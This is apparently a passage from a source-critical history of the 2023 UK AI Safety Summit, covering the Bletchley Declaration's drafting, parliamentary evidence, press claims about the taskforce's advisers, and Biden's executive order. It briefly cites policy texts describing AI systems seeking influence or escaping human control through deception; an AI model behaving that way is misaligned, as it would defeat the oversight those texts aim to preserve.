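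The definition of frontier AI began to include danger in July 2023. On 6 July, Anderljung and many co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, defined frontier AI as highly capable models that might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and defined frontier models as those that surpassed the most advanced existing models. When ministers renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce in September, they described frontier AI in words that Nerlich matched to a GovAI blog post of 10 July.

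An argument on social media prompted Nerlich. On the day the programme came out, Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, wrote that OpenAI had coined the term and that the government had let industry set the agenda. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, asked for his source. He pointed out that the earliest proper definition he could find was in the July paper, and that most of its authors did not work at OpenAI.

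Nerlich's search is good evidence that the phrase is older than the 2023 definitions, but weaker evidence of who first used it for a class of dangerous models. She skimmed the Nexis results, which included hundreds of irrelevant hits on "final" and "new" frontiers, and neither database would show how people talked inside the laboratories. Stilgoe's point about influence is stronger than his etymology. Officials acknowledged in the introduction that they were building on definitions by "various civil society and corporate actors", and the definitions Nerlich found came from the companies and from a research organisation that had written with some of the companies' staff. Ritchie and colleagues write that the notion "proved useful enough to gain currency", but one of those colleagues, Anderljung, helped to define it.

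In early September the government still defined frontier AI by how dangerous it was. By 25 September it defined it by capability, as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. This was easier to apply, because delegates did not have to agree which models were dangerous before discussing them. But it leaves out many of the systems behind present harms, which are not very capable. Software that scores prisoners for parole does one narrow task, so it falls outside the definition however many prisoners it misjudges. Officials made an exception for "specific narrow AI" with dangerous capabilities, which might admit a program built to design toxic chemicals but not the parole software. After Sunak's speech of 26 October, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, objected that task-specific AI was much more common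 than frontier AI and shared most of its risks.

### Which outside views officials recorded

On 31 October the UK government published a summary of what people had told it before the summit. The summary covers 24 events, some held with partners such as the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute. Officials wrote that participants "broadly agreed" with the frontier risks on the agenda. Participants also raised deepfakes, fraud, job losses, bias, autonomous weapons, and the danger that complicated rules would favour the largest companies.

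The summary attributes no view to a named person. Officials warned that an entry could reflect many participants or "at least one", that they had not tested for consensus, and that nobody had needed to give evidence. The broad agreement is therefore the officials' own impression. The summary is also vaguer than campaigners' public complaints. It mentions bias and jobs in general terms, but does not mention biometric surveillance, predictive policing or dismissal by algorithm, all of which the letter to Sunak had named the day before. Perhaps nobody raised them at these events, or perhaps whoever wrote the summary reduced them to "bias".

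It is also hard to tell which ideas came from outside government. According to the summary, a key theme was the need for a clearer picture of the evidence on AI risks, and an assessment drawing on evidence from around the world would have significant benefits. The government had proposed such an assessment by then. Bloomberg's reporters saw the proposal in papers accompanying a draft declaration dated 16 October (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*). Two of the four original partner events took place before that date and two after it. Participants may have given officials the idea, or officials may have paid most attention to those who agreed with a plan they already had.

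Eight outside experts reviewed the UK government's discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, including Bengio; Paul Christiano, who works on keeping advanced AI under control; and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The paper discusses societal harms first, including false information, effects on the labour market and bias, and then misuse and loss of control. It acknowledges that some experts thought some of the risks were overstated, and that many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect AI to match human performance within twenty years. It does not say which reviewer, if any, asked for these passages, and notes that the panel "only provided comments for consideration".

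The government last updated the online version of the paper in April 2025, so its wording may differ from that of 2023. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) dates the paper 25 October, but the UK government's press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* gives Thursday 26 October. The press release is the better source for the date because it was issued that day.

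Named opinions are easier to find in records the government did not write. A week before the summit, the think tank Chatham House recorded a public panel that included Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. She called the summit's focus "a bit too narrow" and said that Britain's regulators probably could not yet regulate the algorithms already in use, though the government had decided to leave bias to them. Bengio, whom the government chose to lead the summit's report on the evidence, spoke on the same panel in support of work on frontier risks. But he also went beyond the introduction's two risks, saying that one of his greatest worries was damage to financial systems, democracy and job markets.

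### The Bletchley Declaration

On 1 November the governments at the summit agreed a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It starts with the benefits of AI and then turns to systems already in use in housing, employment, education, health and justice. The first risks it mentions are in "domains of daily life". The signatories listed human rights, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection among the matters needing attention, added deceptive content, and called all of these "critically important".

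The signatories then turned to frontier AI. They wrote that risks might arise from deliberate misuse or from problems of control, and that they were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity, biotechnology and models amplifying disinformation. In their strongest sentence, they wrote of the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They called understanding these risks "especially urgent", whereas for the daily-life risks they affirmed only "the necessity and urgency" of addressing them.

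The signatories gave priority to frontier AI, although the order of the Declaration's paragraphs suggests otherwise. They welcomed the work other bodies were already doing on the risks of daily life, but for frontier AI they set their own agenda, which was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop national policies that included safety testing and more openness from companies. The Declaration included employment tools and housing software, which the limit on which systems the summit covered had kept out of the programme, only as a subject for other meetings.

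A comparison with the draft of 16 October shows which words the negotiators changed. Milligan and Deutsch quoted only parts of the draft, so their report does not show whether it already included the paragraph on daily life.

| Draft of 16 October | Declaration of 1 November |
|---|---|
| AI "must be" designed to be safe | AI "should be" designed to be safe |
| "The most significant of these risks arise from" misuse or control | "Substantial risks may arise from" misuse or control |
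| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |

The Declaration kept the word "catastrophic" but not "dangerous", which appears four times in the quoted parts of the draft. The change to the passage on control matters more. The draft described machines that might pursue power, while the Declaration describes systems that might fail to do what people intended, a risk that many engineers would accept even if they think power-seeking machines are fanciful. There is no public record of who asked for the change. The European Commission is unlikely to have asked for weaker wording, because according to Bloomberg it wanted any agreed approach to cover loss of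 control.

The Declaration does not use the words "existential" or "extinction", although Sunak had put his name to "existential threats" in May. It also does not mention surveillance, job losses, military uses, elections or the open release of models. The UK government's chair's summary does mention elections, open models and military AI, evidently because Britain wrote it alone and did not need 27 other countries and the European Union to agree. In it, officials reported that participants found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing", and also that participants wanted current harms tackled with the same urgency. They did not say how many held each view.

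The Declaration's web page has also changed. It now includes a note that New Zealand joined in October 2024, so New Zealand was not an original signatory.

### Clifford and Mian before the Commons committee

On 8 November Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, gave evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which had put bias first on its list of challenges in August. Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, sat beside him. The transcript is titled *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

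Greg Clark, the chair, began by asking how Clifford defined safety. Clifford answered that existing models had already surprised the people who built them. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected developers to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. He said that greater spending reliably produced more capable models, but nobody could predict which specific abilities they would gain, and by default almost anyone would be able to use them, including people who wished to do harm. He therefore defined safety as controlling access to dangerous capabilities and making sure that systems did what their users intended. These two aims correspond almost exactly to the two risks in the September introduction.

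Clark then asked whether unacceptable bias by an AI was a safety risk. "I think it is a safety risk," Clifford replied. When Clark later asked which points had been hardest to agree on, Clifford named three: open models, the position of countries that do not build AI, and how far bias and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues. He also said the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk". His answers about bias are compatible, since he first gave his own opinion and then described a disagreement among governments. But together they show that the summit had not settled how far bias counted as a safety issue, which someone announcing its success would have had little reason to mention.

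Clifford denied that the organisers had excluded bias. He said the new AI Safety Institute had shown one session that a model gave less ambitious advice when there were cues that the person asking was working class. He also told the MPs that the Declaration dealt with whether AI could help a terrorist build a biological weapon. The Declaration mentions "biotechnology" but not that specific risk.

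Mian's evidence reveals more about the language officials used. He said the divide between people worried about present risks and people worried about existential ones had been "massively oversold". But when asked to compare British and European rules, he separated "the safety side", where the government was investing, from "non-safety issues" in deploying AI, which it was leaving to existing regulators. Clark returned to his opening question and asked whether bias in tenant screening was not a safety matter. Mian replied that safety included "issues that are presenting now". His earlier distinction, however, matches the division of labour in the September introduction. He probably made it without thinking, and it is better evidence of how the department sorted its work than the answer he gave when challenged.

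Clifford and Mian could not choose the subject, leave out awkward matters or edit their answers afterwards, as a blogger can. MPs chose the questions and followed up on them, and Parliament published a transcript. Parliament can also treat deliberately misleading a committee as contempt. But Clifford and Mian were defending the summit against questioning, which a blogger doesn't have to do. Civil servants by convention speak to committees for their ministers, and Clifford declined "for obvious reasons" to discuss the content of negotiations. A hearing is good for testing claims and finding where a position is weak, but a blog written the same evening may be better for learning what its author noticed unprompted.

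Clifford's knowledge also had limits. He told the MPs that he had arrived in the department ten weeks earlier, at about the end of August, only days before the government published its objectives. He was already advising Sunak on the taskforce in the spring, so he was well placed to report the prime minister's reasoning, but he was describing someone else's thinking and introduced it with "I think". He should have known a great deal about the changes made in September and October, but he described the broader agenda as though the organisers had always intended it and did not mention the September introduction.

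### Why the scope moved

Officials gave several public reasons for the narrow scope. In the press release of 27 October, Hogarth said they had chosen frontier AI "very deliberately" because those models were the most capable. Tech Monitor's report on the programme quoted a statement that frontier risks were "most urgent" because the technology was moving so fast. Clifford made the same point more fully in his argument about the models expected in 2024. The introduction gave another reason, that other bodies were already dealing with bias.

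The claim about other bodies has some support. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that the government had defined the scope precisely and that existing international forums concentrated on other aspects of AI or on richer countries. But he also listed nine countries at Bletchley, including China, Kenya and Nigeria, that belonged to none of the three forums he named, so their governments could not discuss bias in those forums.

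Britain's own arrangements were also limited. Clark noted that the government's standard for disclosing how public bodies use algorithms was voluntary, had produced six reports in over a year and did not appear in the white paper. Mian accepted that the standard needed more work but said the data protection regulator had already used its existing powers to take enforcement action. Officials may have sincerely thought that bias was being dealt with, but the evidence for this is mixed.

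None of these reasons explains why bias was back on the agenda by 16 October. Campaigners may have influenced the programme, but not through the letter to Sunak, which came out two weeks later. Donelan had met civil society groups in late August. The Turing Institute and British Academy events took place on 11 and 12 October, which left little time to change a programme due on the 16th. Officials promised that the events would "feed directly into the summit planning", but their summary gives no example of a resulting change.

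Other governments may also have prompted the change, since Clifford described broad disagreement over whether bias belonged under safety, and many countries would have been reluctant to accept an invitation that ignored their main concerns. A simpler possibility is that officials had planned the session all along. The discussion paper treats societal harms as one of three kinds of frontier risk. It is long and eight experts reviewed it, so work on it must have begun weeks before 26 October, and its headings were probably settled before the programme came out. In that case, the September introduction was an early and rather narrow summary of a broader plan, and the apparent retreat was partly a correction.

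The drafts would help to decide between these explanations. The first to request is the version of the programme that officials sent to Donelan for approval. The negotiating texts of the Declaration will be harder to obtain, because they contain other governments' views.

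## Press investigations of the UK taskforce

While officials were deciding what the Bletchley summit would cover, journalists were investigating their advisers. That autumn, several claimed that a network linked to effective altruism and the AI companies had steered British policy towards the risk of a far-off catastrophe. Effective altruism is a movement for directing money and careers to where they do the most good. Many of its early followers gave to global health charities, but by 2023 preventing an AI catastrophe was one of its main causes, and its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, was paying for much of the research on it.

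Stories of this kind usually claim that certain people had ties to the movement or to AI companies, that those people held government posts, and that the ties changed what the government decided. Grant records can establish the ties and government press releases the posts, but showing that a tie changed a decision takes evidence about the decision itself.

### What The Citizens documented

The most detailed investigation, Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, came out on 30 October, the same day as the campaigners' press release about their letter to Sunak. It presents research by The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit that works on democracy, data and disinformation. The Citizens also produced a briefing with the same findings, so the two texts count as one source. The group took part in the dispute it was reporting on, because in the week of the summit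 it accused technology companies of distracting the public from present problems.

The investigators used public material, including biographies, news of investment rounds, company blogs and funders' lists of grants. They focused on four people attached to the taskforce.

| Person | Role | Main ties documented |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board; Sunak's representative for the summit | Two co-founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had invested in his company, Entrepreneur First |
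| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | Google had given his institute, Mila, $10 million since 2016 |
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Worked at OpenAI until 2021; advised Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million |
| David Krueger | Researcher | About $2.3 million in grants from funders linked to effective altruism |

The ties the briefing reports appear well supported. The most awkward is that Christiano was living with Open Philanthropy's executive director when Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI. The briefing links to Open Philanthropy's own published disclosure of this, and a funder has no reason to invent a conflict of interest.

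Some of the descriptions are less precise than the records they draw on. Byline Times defines effective altruism by the idea of "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate, but Christiano and Krueger were researchers, and Krueger received donations. The article also says Krueger "personally received" the $2.3 million. The briefing lists five grants that add up to that amount, but Krueger led a university research group, and grants of that size usually pay for students, staff and computers.

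Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the government progress report that Ian Hogarth issued as chair on 7 September, confirms that all four held posts. It mentions Christiano's time at OpenAI and Clifford's company, so the government was not hiding those connections. But the technology department did not answer when The Citizens asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

The progress report also shows whom the investigators left out. The other four of the advisory board's seven members were the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser, the chief scientific adviser for national security, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Byline Times did not report that the security services had as many seats as the people under suspicion. The investigators also missed evidence that supported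 their case. The taskforce had recruited staff from the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, and from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, and said it would work with both organisations. Open Philanthropy had funded both.

### Did the ties change decisions?

Byline Times says the group "risks being unduly influenced" and "may make decisions" that neglect public safety. The briefing goes further, saying its analysis "makes clear" why existential risk was on the summit's agenda, which it attributes to the combined influence of large technology companies and effective altruism. Neither identifies a decision that any of the four people changed.

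The dates weaken the briefing's account. Sunak was talking about extreme risks in June, before the government announced the advisory board in September. Of the four, only Clifford is known to have been advising the government before the change. The summit's scope also widened while all four held their posts. Officials added bias to the programme in October, and Bengio and Christiano both reviewed a discussion paper that discussed societal harms first.

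The ties do not predict people's opinions very well either. Google gave money to Bengio's institute, yet he signed the letter calling for a pause that would have stopped Google from training its largest models. Neil Lawrence, who signed the letter to Sunak, holds a Cambridge professorship named after DeepMind. The investigators' method would also link him to DeepMind, but he was one of the summit's better-known critics.

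A Guardian writer asked who gains from an apocalyptic emphasis. The usual answer is the largest AI companies, since the alarm might provide a distraction and lead to rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the report of a House of Lords inquiry, records that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave a similar warning about a "government‑protected cartel". The firm invests in start-ups that strict rules might hurt, so it also had something to gain from its argument. Knowing who gains from the alarm is a good way to decide whom to investigate, but it doesn't show that they did anything to cause it.

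The Citizens thought alarm about AI served the technology industry, but critics such as David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI, have since used the same ties to argue that it holds the industry back. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks accused Open Philanthropy of buying a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. His evidence was a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. China and the United States differ in so many ways that the poll is very weak evidence about one funder's influence. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work on managing AI's risks and realising its benefits.

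The decision most likely to have been affected by a tie is the taskforce's choice of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) testing team as a partner, which the investigators mention only in passing. Christiano had co-founded ARC, and the report that announced the partnership also announced his seat on the board. If he recommended the team, his tie to ARC probably changed the decision. But the team had already tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic, which very few organisations had done, so officials might have chosen it anyway. The board's minutes or Christiano's declaration of interests would show whether he stayed out of the choice.

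The thesis is easier to defend in a weaker form, in which shared beliefs mattered more than money. When Hogarth became chair in June, he invited AI specialists and safety researchers worldwide to get in touch. Somebody with no connection to him copied the invitation to the Effective Altruism Forum, in *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, adding that Hogarth "seems to take X-risks from AI seriously". The invitation was open to everyone, but this recommendation to one community probably affected who applied. The post also points to Hogarth's Financial Times essay about slowing the race to build "God-like" AI, so his fears were already in print when ministers appointed him. In this case the government seems to have attracted the network at least as much as the network influenced the government.

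Company staff also gave advice publicly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (Clark, 2023) two and a half weeks after Hogarth's appointment. His interest was plain, and anyone can compare his suggestions with what the taskforce did. That comparison is a better test of influence than a list of investors, but a match may not show influence, because the June announcement had already committed the taskforce to safety research and early access to models.

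Officials gave a different account of the taskforce's origins. In the published transcript of a House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee session on 28 November, the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, conceded that the government's emphasis had moved to safety after the white paper. Lizzie Greenhalgh, a civil servant, credited "the AI Council and others" with driving the taskforce's creation. Ministers had disbanded the council, a panel of outside advisers that had included Lawrence. Peers had just asked whether the government had unfairly blamed the council, so Greenhalgh had a reason to be generous. But if she was right, some of the people who helped create the taskforce later objected to its priorities.

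### Hogarth's investments

Neither text by The Citizens examines the clearest financial conflict of interest on the taskforce. The chair, Hogarth, had invested in companies whose models the taskforce would test. When the UK government announced his appointment in June, it said that measures to deal with each conflict were being put in place "with effect from the start of his role", but the details did not emerge until much later.

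Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, asked for them on 22 September. On 19 October the department's most senior civil servant wrote that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but that it was "commercially sensitive" and would stay private (Munby, 2023). Four months after the appointment, Munby still wrote that they "are putting in place" the arrangements for each holding. The committee released her letter on 26 October, according to the list of publications on UK Parliament's *Large language models*. The Byline Times article, published four days later, does not mention the letter.

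DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, whose current version dates from February 2025, lists four holdings that fell within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold the first three, along with his stake in Faculty, another AI company, which the department thought was outside the taskforce's scope. He sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, so nothing he did in office could have increased what he received for them. He arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI and agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest.

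He remained a partner at Plural, his investment fund. According to the note, he would take no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies the institute might test, which implies that the fund could still hold such stakes.

Hogarth gave his account to the New York Times in 2026, in the article reprinted by The Star. He called the Anthropic sale "expensive" but right, and said it "wasn't a trivial decision" for someone with a mortgage. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, by the time of the interview, might soon be worth $900 billion. His account flatters him, but the department's note supports what he said about the sale and the price. Neither source gives the size of the stake or the date of the sale, so they do not show how long he chaired the taskforce while owning the shares.

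The Lords committee questioned Hogarth in public and Munby in private. Its 2024 report found "no suggestion of a link" between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy. The committee had more information than the journalists, but it did not have the government's internal emails, and readers cannot check what Munby told it. It still recommended that the government publish, within six months of any such appointment, a statement that the safeguards were complete. It also called the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the people who regulate it, "real and growing". By May 2024, according to Computer Weekly, Stowell was complaining that the government had done too little about this.

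A similar problem arose with Clifford in 2026, while he was chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder. According to McDonald (2026), a minister's letter to Parliament, officials learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to join Anthropic, and in August agreed safeguards that would let him keep both jobs. The Anthropic job became public on 2 September. Two days later, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) called it a "clear conflict of interest", and on 6 September he decided to resign from ARIA. He said on X that he did not want to distract from the agency's work, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The next day, the Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026)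 asked ministers to publish their assessment.

Clifford's 2026 job with Anthropic does not prove that the reporters of 2023 were right. They had tied him to DeepMind, which competes with Anthropic, and a later job cannot show why he gave particular advice in 2023. The same applies to Sunak, who asked to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, according to *Business appointment application* (2025), a letter from ACOBA, the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs. These later jobs matter more for judging what the two men have said since. The reprinted New York Times article in which Sunak recalled the Downing Street meeting does not mention his own connection with Anthropic.

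### The shortage of experts

The taskforce's main defence was that it had few people to choose from. Hogarth wrote in the progress report that when he arrived, a department of about 1,500 civil servants had one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to work there. Eleven weeks later the team had a combined 50 years of such experience. Most people who knew how to test the largest models had learned it at the companies that built them or in the small field of AI safety research, where Open Philanthropy was a major funder. Excluding everyone with ties to the companies or that field would have left the government relying on the companies' own tests.

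This is a good defence of the technical appointments but a weaker one of the advisory board. At a hearing on 12 September, transcribed in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), Baroness Harding told Hogarth that his board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She reminded him that Mary Warnock, who led the 1980s inquiry that shaped Britain's law on embryo research, was a philosopher. Hogarth asked for patience and said more members would follow. The board already included a family doctor, so the taskforce evidently did not require members to be AI specialists. People who study discrimination or working conditions were not scarce in 2023, and dozens of them signed the letter to Sunak.

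The gap narrowed later. In November Sam Cannicott, a civil servant, told the same committee that Rumman Chowdhury, who had worked on the government's data ethics board, had joined the institute's board.

### Unnamed sources and repeated stories

WIRED's report before the summit relied on unnamed sources, who expected Britain to launch a safety institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* confirms that they were correct. A correct forecast suggests that a source was close to the plans, but only if the source made it before Sunak announced the institute in his speech of 26 October. It is much weaker evidence that the same source was right about other things, such as whether a negotiation was chaotic or what somebody else's motives were.

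People involved in negotiations often have good reasons to stay anonymous, since a civil servant can lose a job for talking to a reporter. But an official who says that another government is blocking the text may be describing the negotiations or trying to embarrass that government into giving way, and readers cannot tell which from the quotation. The reporter knows the source's position and can allow for it, but the reader usually cannot. An anonymous source can therefore establish that a dispute existed, or supply a detail that someone can check later, but one interested person's word is poor evidence of how many people agreed or why a government did something. Bloomberg's report on the draft declaration is stronger evidence because its reporters saw and quoted the document, so readers do not have to rely on the leaker's honesty.

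In *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?*, published in the online magazine Spiked in December, Orlowski (2023) quoted an unnamed "Whitehall insider" as saying that anyone who questioned the fear of AI could forget about a career in government. The remark includes no name, date or incident to check, so it shows at most that one person felt that way. Orlowski nevertheless concluded that "the weirdos have captured Westminster", and so stated as fact what Byline Times had described as a risk six weeks earlier.

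The thesis looked so well established partly because its supporters cited the same article, Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, published in Politico on 14 September. Byline Times refers readers to it for further concerns about ARC, and the briefing by The Citizens links to it. The Lords report cites it twice, once for what critics were saying and once to show public interest in Hogarth. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* later cites it to support a stronger claim, that worries about existential risk had often "eclipsed" material harms in policy fights. These five publications contain only two investigations, Clarke's and that of The Citizens, and the second drew partly on the first.

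The Lords report cited the article as evidence that a complaint existed, without endorsing it. Later readers can easily miss this and cite the Lords as having confirmed the story. Lawrence's warning of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture" can lose its context too, because the report quotes it in a passage that also covers catastrophic risk. In the transcript, he was talking about large technology companies that wanted to keep their systems closed to competitors, and he did not mention effective altruism.

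## Biden's executive order and Harris's London speech

On Monday 30 October 2023, while reporters in London were asking who had narrowed the British government's view of AI, Biden signed an executive order that took a much broader view. An executive order gives instructions to federal departments, relies on existing laws and needs no vote in Congress. Two days later, on the first day of the Bletchley summit, Vice-President Kamala Harris spoke about AI safety at the US Embassy in London. The Senate held two of its closed forums the same day.

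The full text of the order and a transcript of the speech are public. To explain why they took the form they did and came out that week, which is harder to establish, historians depend mostly on stories that White House aides told reporters and on remarks by unnamed officials.

### What Biden ordered

The order takes up about 35 pages of the American government's official journal, where it appears as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). A rough page count gives these shares:

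| Part of the order | Share of the text |
|---|---|
| Safety and security | 24% |
| (within it, the duty to report large models and computing clusters) | (2%) |
| Workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy | 23% |
| Innovation and competition | 16% |
| The government's own use of AI | 15% |
| Principles, definitions, foreign policy and administration | 22% |

The reporting requirement was the part of the order that dealt most directly with frontier models. Biden gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyber attacks, and escaping human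 control through deception. The definition covered the same two risks, misuse and loss of control, that British officials had chosen in September for their summit.

A model's size alone does not show whether it has such abilities, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Secretary set better conditions. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also applied to anyone with a computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would need about eleven and a half days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold.

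The order required companies to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. It did not require them to get permission to train or release a model, or to use independent testers. Biden described the rule differently minutes before signing the order. According to the transcript in the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he said it would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before allowing them to be used, and share "rigorous independent test results".

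The order's sections on workers, civil rights and privacy covered much of what the campaigners who wrote to Sunak had complained about. Biden told the Attorney General to report within a year on AI in criminal justice, including police surveillance, predictive policing and parole, which the Bletchley summit did not cover. The housing department had to issue guidance on software that screens tenants. The Labor Secretary had to publish good practice for employers and make clear that workers monitored by AI must still be paid for all their hours. Budget officials had to examine the personal data that agencies buy from brokers.

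However, the shares of the text don't show how much legal force each part had. The 2 per cent on reporting created a new legal duty for companies, while most of the 23 per cent directed departments to write reports and guidance, and only "encouraged" independent regulators to act. The strongest protection against present harms was in the section on the government's own AI, which called for minimum safeguards wherever that AI affected people's rights or safety, including checks for discrimination and a way to appeal to a human. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, told GZERO Media (2023) that the order still did not prohibit really harmful uses in federal law enforcement.

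The White House placed a legal duty on the developers of frontier models, while Sunak had just said that Britain would not rush to regulate. This complicates the contrast that the press drew that week. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) reported that Sunak had concentrated on doomsday scenarios and the White House on tangible problems, which is a fair account of what the two governments talked about.

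*The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (Political Wire, 2023) quotes Politico's view that the order's vast scale suggested an attempt to "paper over" tension between rival AI factions in Washington. The text fits this reading, since both camps could find their concerns in it. On one side, labour and civil rights groups had pushed the White House to address real-world harms, as Boak and O'Brien reported for the Associated Press in *Biden signing new AI order* (2023). But an order addressed to most of the federal government would be long anyway, so its length is weak evidence of a motive.

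President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. He then ordered officials to review everything the government had done under it (Federal Register, 2025).

### Harris and the word "existential"

According to the White House transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Harris began her embassy speech with frontier AI risks. She described cyber attacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed biological weapons that could endanger millions. She called these threats profound and said that people often referred to them as the "existential threats of AI" because they could endanger humanity's existence. She then turned to threats that were already causing harm and that "to many people, also feel existential".

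If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan, Harris asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, a young father wrongly jailed because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy whose citizens cannot tell fact from fiction. She concluded that a definition of AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

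Harris took the word "existential" from those warning of a threat to humanity and applied it to harms to individuals and families. The extinction statement and Sunak's speeches had described a danger to everyone, while her examples were threats to one man's health, one woman's safety and one family. The word had come to mark the dangers that deserved attention first, and she claimed that priority for harms that the summit's organisers had at first left to other bodies.

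Other critics, including those who wrote to Sunak, had dismissed talk of catastrophe as speculation, which invited a dispute over how likely it was. Harris avoided that dispute by accepting the catastrophic threats and adding to them. She could also hardly dismiss the danger two days after Biden had signed rules on dangerous models.

Her argument is weaker as a guide to priorities. A wrongly jailed father has certainly been harmed, and a court can release him, whereas a catastrophe is uncertain, would affect far more people, and might be impossible to undo. Calling both "existential" establishes that both matter, but it doesn't help an official divide a budget. Harris had also stretched the word before she reached her own examples, by applying it to attacks that could endanger millions but would not cause extinction. Sunak's adviser Matt Clifford had made that distinction in June. Harris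 gave no example of AI escaping human control, the danger people most often called existential, although Biden's order included it in the definition of a dangerous model.

The definition of safety probably mattered more than the wordplay. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told ITPro Today that Sunak had chosen to focus on existential risk to avoid duplicating work in forums such as the G7. That division of labour works only if safety means something narrower than all the harms of AI. Harris included all of those harms in her definition, at an event timed to coincide with Sunak's AI safety summit.

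The transcript does not show who wrote the speech, but its emphasis was not new. Harris reminded her audience that the administration had drawn up a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt with discrimination and privacy, before generative AI became famous. ITPro Today reported, citing one unnamed person familiar with the effort, that her office had helped get civil society leaders invited to Bletchley. It listed among those expected Deborah Raji, who had argued at the first Senate forum for attention to existing errors. The source may well have been close to Harris, and the story flatters her, but it is specific enough to check against British invitation records.

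In his Spectator article *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI*, Colwell dismissed the speech as "14 minutes of waffle" and wrote that AI was generally agreed to be the most important issue facing humanity. He was judging Harris by the view of AI she was trying to broaden, so his review is better evidence of how established that view had become in parts of the British press than of how well she argued.

### The president and the film

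Boak and O'Brien's article, published on the morning of the signing, contains the best-known story about the order's origins. One weekend at Camp David, Biden and Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

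Reed was there and gave his account under his own name. The film opened only in July, so he was speaking within months of the viewing. His account is good evidence that the two men watched it and reasonable evidence that Biden reacted. Reed doesn't claim that the film caused the order, and he assumes that Biden was probably already worried.

The story appeared alongside others that portrayed Biden as curious and personally involved: he had seen fake images of his dog, let a 30-minute meeting run to 70, and told his staff that they could not move at a normal government pace. All of these stories came from the White House on a day when it wanted attention for the order. Reed also had an interest in the order's success, because it made the deputy chief of staff for policy, his own post, chair of a new White House AI Council.

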